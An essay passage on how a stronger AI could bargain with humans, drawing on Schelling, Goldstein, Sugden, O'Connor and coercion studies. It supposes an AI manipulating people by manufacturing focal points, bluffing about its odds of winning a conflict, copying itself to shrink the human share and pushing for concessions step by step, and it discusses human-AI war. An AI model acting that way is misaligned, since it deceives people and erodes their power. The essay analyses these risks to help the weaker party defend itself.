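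An AI can also influence a bargain by advising one of the people in it. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave players in a trading game an AI that could advise them, coach them or trade for them. The AI achieved more when it traded directly, and the paper examined whether this was because people changed its proposals in the other roles. If people often revise or reject an adviser's suggestions, the adviser has less control over the agenda than a delegate that trades for them. But an adviser works for one side, unlike the mediator in Schelling's lost-money game, whose suggested division every player followed. None of these experiments tested whether people would follow an AI mediator in the same way.

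None of these studies tested whether a stronger AI could get people to settle where it wanted by deliberately arranging the cues before a negotiation. A direct test could use a sum for which equal shares, equal gains and proportional shares give different answers, with both sides knowing all the payoffs. An AI with a stake in the result would write the background document for some negotiations, and a neutral researcher would write it for the rest. If the AI's documents moved settlements in its favour, the experimenters could check whether those documents had also changed what each person expected the AI to accept. They could also reveal who wrote the document to only some participants, to see whether suspicion weakens the effect.

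## Whether a manufactured focal point still protects the weaker party

Suppose an AI could reliably get people to settle for 20 of the 100 units when they would otherwise have held out for 50. The people would lose 30 units, but each side would still expect the other to accept the division. Without a focal point, the talks might end in conflict, which would leave the people with 10.

Goldstein warns that humans and AIs may share few of the limits that restrain wars between people, and models the danger as a game in which each side chooses how to fight.

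| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4 each | Humans 0, AI 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | Humans 0.3, AI 0 | 0.1 each |

Both sides do best if both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Let *q* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 0.4*q*, while total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), so holding back is better only if *q* is above one half. Each side therefore has to think the other is more likely than not to respect a limit, and both must have the same limit in mind.

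Goldstein agrees with Schelling that limits work best when each side can answer a violation in kind. A country that bombs its enemy's cities can expect to lose cities of its own, but AIs may have no cities or civilians to lose. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so humans might be unable to attack them without killing their own people. Biological weapons might not harm AIs, so a ban on them might protect only humans. Even a policy of treating others as they treat you requires both sides to agree on what counts as the same treatment.

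His remedies would create some of the missing symmetry. Humans could keep military AIs separate from civilian ones, or give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, with borders that both sides could observe. Szilard's price list, which pairs each city with a computing cluster, would do the same for attacks on cities. But whoever designed these limits could make them favour one side. For example, an AI that drafted the list might pair a city of ten million people with a cluster it could replace within a month.

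Even a biased list could be better for the humans than no list. In Goldstein's game, moving from total to limited war raises each side's payoff by 0.3, so the humans would benefit from any list that limited the war, as long as its bias lowered their payoff by less than 0.3. But if losing the cluster hardly hurt the AI, it might do better by attacking the city than by holding back, and the list would then restrain only the humans.

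### The floor at 10

The humans' disagreement payoff is 10, so a focal point at 20 leaves them 10 units better off than refusing. Their ability to refuse protects them from getting less than 10, whichever number stands out, but this protection fails if the AI can change what they would get by refusing.

The AI could do this by becoming more likely to win a conflict or by making conflict more destructive.

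| Change | Humans' conflict payoff | AI's conflict payoff | Human share under equal gains | Human share under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 35 | 20 |
| AI's chance of winning rises from 80 to 90 per cent | 5 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Conflict destroys 80 units instead of 50 | 4 | 16 | 44 | 20 |

Better odds help the AI under both rules. Greater destruction lowers the humans' floor to 4, but it reduces the AI's own conflict payoff by 24 units and raises the humans' share under equal gains to 44. An AI that makes conflict more destructive therefore also has to keep attention away from equal gains. If it can, the lower floor lets it build a focal point at 5.

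The AI could also change what the humans believe about the payoffs without changing the payoffs themselves. If it convinced them that it would win 96 times in 100, they would expect only 2 units from conflict and might accept 5, although conflict would really give them 10. Goldstein argues that the odds would be hard to check because nobody knows how to turn scores on AI tests into chances of victory, there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and both sides would have an incentive to bluff.

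He also expects some people to make the opposite mistake. Leaders who think AIs will always be docile may feel certain of winning, and would then expect 50 units from conflict and refuse 35. In that case, accurate information about the AI's strength would help both sides. Whichever mistake the humans are likely to make, they need an estimate of their own disagreement payoff that does not come from the AI.

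An unequal deal can lower the weaker party's floor in the next one. If the AI spends some of its extra 30 units on computing power, it may enter the next negotiation with a 90 per cent chance of winning, as in the table's second row. *Power and the Evolution of Inequity*, a chapter of the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness*, describes a similar process among social groups. Powerful groups often gain an advantage as conventions for dividing resources form, and the disadvantages this creates for other groups can compound.

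If the weaker party has no power at all, nothing guarantees it a minimum share. The philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to ever resist people or make them feel the effects of their resentment. He thought people would owe these creatures gentle treatment, but not justice or property. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) replies to the charge that this view abandons the vulnerable. Hume also recognised duties of humanity, such as a father's duty to care for his children, and Sugden thinks Hume considered them just as strict as duties of justice. But in Hume's theory those duties come from sympathy, so they would protect people from a more powerful AI only if the AI had sympathy for them.

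### Whether the AI would stop at 20

The floor doesn't protect the 10 units between it and 20. Those are safe only if the AI stops at 20, and an AI that made 20 stand out may be able to do the same for a lower number. It will stop only if it would lose more than it would gain by making another focal point. It could lose, for example, if the humans refuse to go along and the talks end in conflict.

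| Change in the human share | AI's gain if the humans accept | AI's loss if conflict follows | Highest risk of conflict worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 20 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 20 to 19 | 1 | 40 | 2.4% |
| 20 to 15 | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| 20 to 11 | 9 | 40 | 18% |

The last column is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. At a human share of 50, the AI gets only 10 units more than it would from conflict, so it has little to lose by gambling. At a human share of 20, it has 40 units to lose and less than 10 to gain. A focal point that favours its builder gives the builder a reason to keep it, so the AI may be more likely to stop at 20 than it was at 50.

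The expense of promoting a new number has a similar effect. If the AI must spend 15 units to make a number stand out, it comes out ahead by cutting the humans' share from 50 to 20, which gains it 30 units, but not by cutting it from 20 to 11, which gains it 9. This holds only if the AI must spend the 15 units each time the division applies. If it spends them once and the division applies every year for ten years, the cut from 20 to 11 gains it 90 units, and the expense won't deter it.

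The AI could also take a little at a time, like the states that seized small pieces of territory. If each unit it takes carries a 2 per cent risk of conflict, the AI gains from every step down to 11, although the combined risk is about 17 per cent. If the risk is 3 per cent per unit, the AI does better not to take even the first. A slightly greater readiness to resist small losses could protect all 9 units.

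Whether the humans resist depends on what they think will happen next. Suppose the AI asks them to accept 15. If they refuse, either the AI goes back to 20 or there is a conflict and they get 10. If they expect 15 to last, they should refuse only if they think the AI is more than 50 per cent likely to back down. If they expect the AI to push them down to 11 later, they should refuse if they think it is more than 10 per cent likely to back down. An AI that people expect to keep pushing will therefore meet more resistance than one they expect to stop.

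The AI also needs a reason for the new number. The proportional rule gives 20, and none of the three obvious rules gives 11 under the current facts. But an AI that can copy itself can change how many individuals there are. With eight AIs for every human, an equal share for each individual leaves the humans with 100 ÷ 9, or about 11 units, and the AI can defend this with the same principle of equality that once gave them 50.

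*Parable of the Dammed*, a story by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about changing the facts in this way. Two families end a feud by making a river their border. A couple from one family then drops stones into the water along their own bank, which pushes the river into the other family's land. In one ending, they work too fast and the feud resumes, with the river now useless as a border. In another, their descendants continue for generations without anybody noticing, and the other family dies out. In most versions, though, the other family also builds a dam, and both go bankrupt trying to build the higher wall.

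Wentworth compares this last ending to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest bidder wins. The AI and the humans could get into one if one side promoted 20 and the other promoted 50. The two numbers are only 30 units apart, but a side that had already spent 20 units and was about to lose would still gain by spending another 5 to win. The slow ending is worse for the weaker party, and it is plausible because people in Project Deal did not seem to notice when they had the weaker agent.

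### Trust once one side can move the point

Wentworth argues that natural focal points work because nobody can adjust them by lying. Two friends in different parts of New York might agree by phone to meet halfway. Each can shorten his own walk by lying about where he is, and if both know this, neither believes the other. They can still choose a famous landmark when talking doesn't help, because neither can change its location by lying.

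A manufactured focal point lacks this advantage but can still coordinate people, as the letter R did in Schelling's game, where the recipients only had to predict a single choice. People who must live with a division for years also need to believe that the other side won't try to change it, and a party that has moved the focal point once has shown that it could move it again.

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in threats between states. A threat works only if the target believes that giving way will end the matter. Schelling wrote that if an army tells its enemy to move back a mile, it also has to convince the enemy that it won't demand a second. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its assurances less believable, because a powerful state can more easily come back for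 more.

They tested this in 2018 by asking 1,028 Americans how the United States should respond if China demanded sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Each respondent also read that China had either kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or since pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

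Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered their belief in the assurance by about 0.2. It also made them less willing to resist, so its effect on the threat outweighed its effect on the assurance. A record of keeping the earlier deal raised belief in the assurance by about 0.3 points, had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. The respondents were members of the public reacting to a hypothetical crisis, and governments with more at stake may weigh the threat and the assurance differently.

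*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that strong states' coercive demands succeed only about a third of the time, and argues that targets often resist because they fear punishment even if they comply. Libya shows that such fears can be reasonable. Its leader, Muammar al-Gadhafi, gave up his nuclear programme after the United States assured him in 2003 that it would not seek to remove him, but in 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that weak states also resist to avoid a reputation for yielding. A challenger may be able to offset that concern by asking for less or offering something in return.

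On either account, an AI that wanted people to accept 20 would benefit from a record of leaving earlier agreements alone, but a new kind of bargainer has no such record. Cebul and colleagues note that reputations can attach to a leader as well as to a state, so people might not credit a new AI model with its predecessor's restraint.

### Unfair conventions that last

An unequal division can survive without much trust if neither side can gain by departing from it alone. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2021), an interview about her book, O'Connor describes unfair conventions as patterns of behaviour or social rules that disadvantage some groups. She uses game theory to explain how they arise from group labels that have nothing to do with the resource at stake.

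In a small example, pairs of people divide 10 units. Each person demands 4, 5 or 6, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10. If everyone demands 5, everyone gets 5. If some people always demand 6 and the rest always demand 4, pairs who both demand 6 get nothing, and pairs who both demand 4 leave 2 units unclaimed. Once both groups do equally well, people average only 4 units.

Suppose everyone is either blue or orange, and that when the two colours meet, blues demand 6 and oranges demand 4. Their demands always add up to the full 10 units, so the two people average 5 units each, as they would with equal shares. An orange person who demands 5 gets nothing, because the demands then exceed 10. O'Connor (2025) calls this use of colour symmetry breaking, because it lets people coordinate on an unequal division. *Inequity and Inequality in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran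 and O'Connor, 2019) reports that inequity is much more likely than equity to emerge in simple models of cultural evolution.

"Human" and "AI" are also labels, and they are harder to confuse than most. If people and AIs bargained with each other every day, a custom of giving the AI more might develop without anybody planning it, so stopping the AI from manufacturing focal points would not guarantee the humans an equal share.

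Sugden's account of Hume explains why an unfair convention might also be worth keeping. It defines a convention as a rule that everyone follows and expects others to follow. Each person prefers to follow it as long as the others do, and everyone is better off than with no rule. A human share of 20 can meet these conditions because it is an equilibrium inside the bargaining range. The conditions don't depend on who invented the rule or whether the weaker party would have preferred a different one.

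Such a rule can even come to seem right. Sugden's *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (2005) argues that a rule is likely to acquire moral force if nearly everyone follows it and each follower benefits when the people they deal with follow it too. Humans who write 20 need the AI to write 20, so this condition can also hold. People might eventually blame anyone who asked for more, much as the students in Binmore and colleagues' experiment came to see what they were used to as fair.

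The humans may still gain by trying to change the convention. Suppose the two sides divide 100 units every year, and if a negotiation fails they lose only that year's gains from agreement. When the human share is 20, a year without agreement leaves the humans 10 units worse off and the AI 40. If one such year raised the human share to 35, the extra 15 units would make up the humans' loss within the following year. If the AI held out and kept the human share at 20, it would need nearly three years to recover its own loss.

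The humans therefore have some bargaining power when a breakdown is temporary. If the breakdown is a war that permanently destroys half the resource, they have a much better case for keeping 20, at least until they find a safer way to change it.

### What the weaker party can do

The weaker party's easiest defence is to add extra information, which led most respondents in Schelling's tax game to return to an equal split. But an AI can write and sort through far more material than the weaker party can. If the file becomes too long to read, the weaker party may ask the AI to summarise it, which lets the AI choose what stands out.

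Proposing 50 before the AI proposes 20 is more promising, and could help the humans even if the two sides then split the difference. The AI might accept the principle of equality but apply it to something else, such as gains over conflict or the number of individuals on each side. So the humans should say what they want to treat equally and why, and keep the AI's conflict payoff in mind to guard against being swayed by its first offer.

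The two sides could agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes a similar argument for companies whose AI systems may later bargain with one another. Today's developers know less than their successors will about who would benefit from each arrangement, so they have less reason to fight over which to choose. In the 100-unit example, suppose each side thinks it equally likely to have a conflict payoff of 10 or 40. Equal gains would then give the humans 35 or 65, and the proportional rule would give them 20 or 80. Both rules give each side an average of 50, the same as equal shares, so neither side gains much by insisting on a particular rule, and a side that dislikes risk will prefer equal shares.

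An AI with better foresight could exploit such an agreement by accepting the proportional rule while the two sides looked evenly matched, if it could predict that it would soon be stronger. Torges also points out that choosing a rule is itself a bargaining problem, because each rule favours somebody. The parties may also have different ideas of a fair offer. He cites research on a game in which one person proposes a division and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

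The humans could ask an independent mediator to write the background study or suggest a division. The AI would then have reason to influence the mediator, perhaps by supplying the mediator's data or software. A reader of *Parable of the Dammed* added an ending in which an arbitrator takes bribes from both families before drawing an arbitrary line. In the discussion that followed, readers pointed out that even an honest arbitrator can impose a personal idea of fairness, unless the families object strongly enough to agree on a replacement. Letting either side dismiss the mediator would limit this power, but the AI could then dismiss any mediator who favoured 50.

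The humans could give the AI fewer chances to describe the problem by refusing its documents and exchanging only numbers. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a more drastic version, in which an agent stops itself from learning what the other has committed to. The other agent then has less reason to rush into an extreme commitment, because doing so can't influence the first agent. But both sides may do this and commit to demands that add up to more than the whole. The AI could also publicise its proposal so widely that the humans could not plausibly claim to have missed it.

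To prevent a slide from 20 to 11, the humans need to make the agreed point hard to move, and careful drafting would help. The families in the parable could have drawn the river's course on a map and agreed that the border would stay there even if the river moved. An agreement between humans and an AI should likewise define the units they are dividing and specify what happens if the number of AIs grows. But the AI would look for something the agreement left out, such as a new resource nobody had thought to count.

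Trade could give a violator more to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. They don't expect the law to enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for a cure for a cancer, and the prospect of many more exchanges would give both sides a reason to stay at peace.

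In the yearly version of the example, the AI gains 5 units a year by moving the human share from 20 to 15. If the humans would respond by ending a trade that is worth 6 units a year to the AI, the AI is better off leaving the share at 20. The AI could prepare for this by learning to do without what humans sell. Salib and Goldstein think people may have something to sell for longer than many expect, because even a party that is better at every task can gain by leaving some tasks to others.

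### Whether an AI could bind itself

The AI may also want a way to promise that it will stop at 20, since people would accept 20 more readily if they believed that division would hold. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers AIs that can let others verify the procedure they will follow in a negotiation. The procedure can include conditions, so an AI might commit never to ask the humans to accept less than 20 as long as they keep to the agreement. Tools for examining an AI's internal workings might help people check this commitment, and developers could require impartial bargaining in a specification that outsiders can audit.

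The same ability could make the AI more dangerous, because an AI that can bind itself to leave the humans 20 can also bind itself to leave them only 11. Under one procedure in the model, a bargainer demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Humans can't open their own decision-making to inspection, so they would struggle to prove that they would refuse. A known policy of rejecting unfair offers would make them harder to exploit, as Torges suggests for AI systems, but it could also lead to conflict if the AI disagreed about what was unfair.

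In the model, every commitment is fully credible and neither side has private information. These are strong assumptions when humans bargain with a much more capable AI. The humans might have to rely on the AI to explain the code they were supposed to be checking. They would also have to make sure the commitment covered later versions of the AI and limited how it could describe or count the units, as well as how many it could demand. Developers can ask for such commitments most easily while they still control the AI's training, before it becomes the stronger party.
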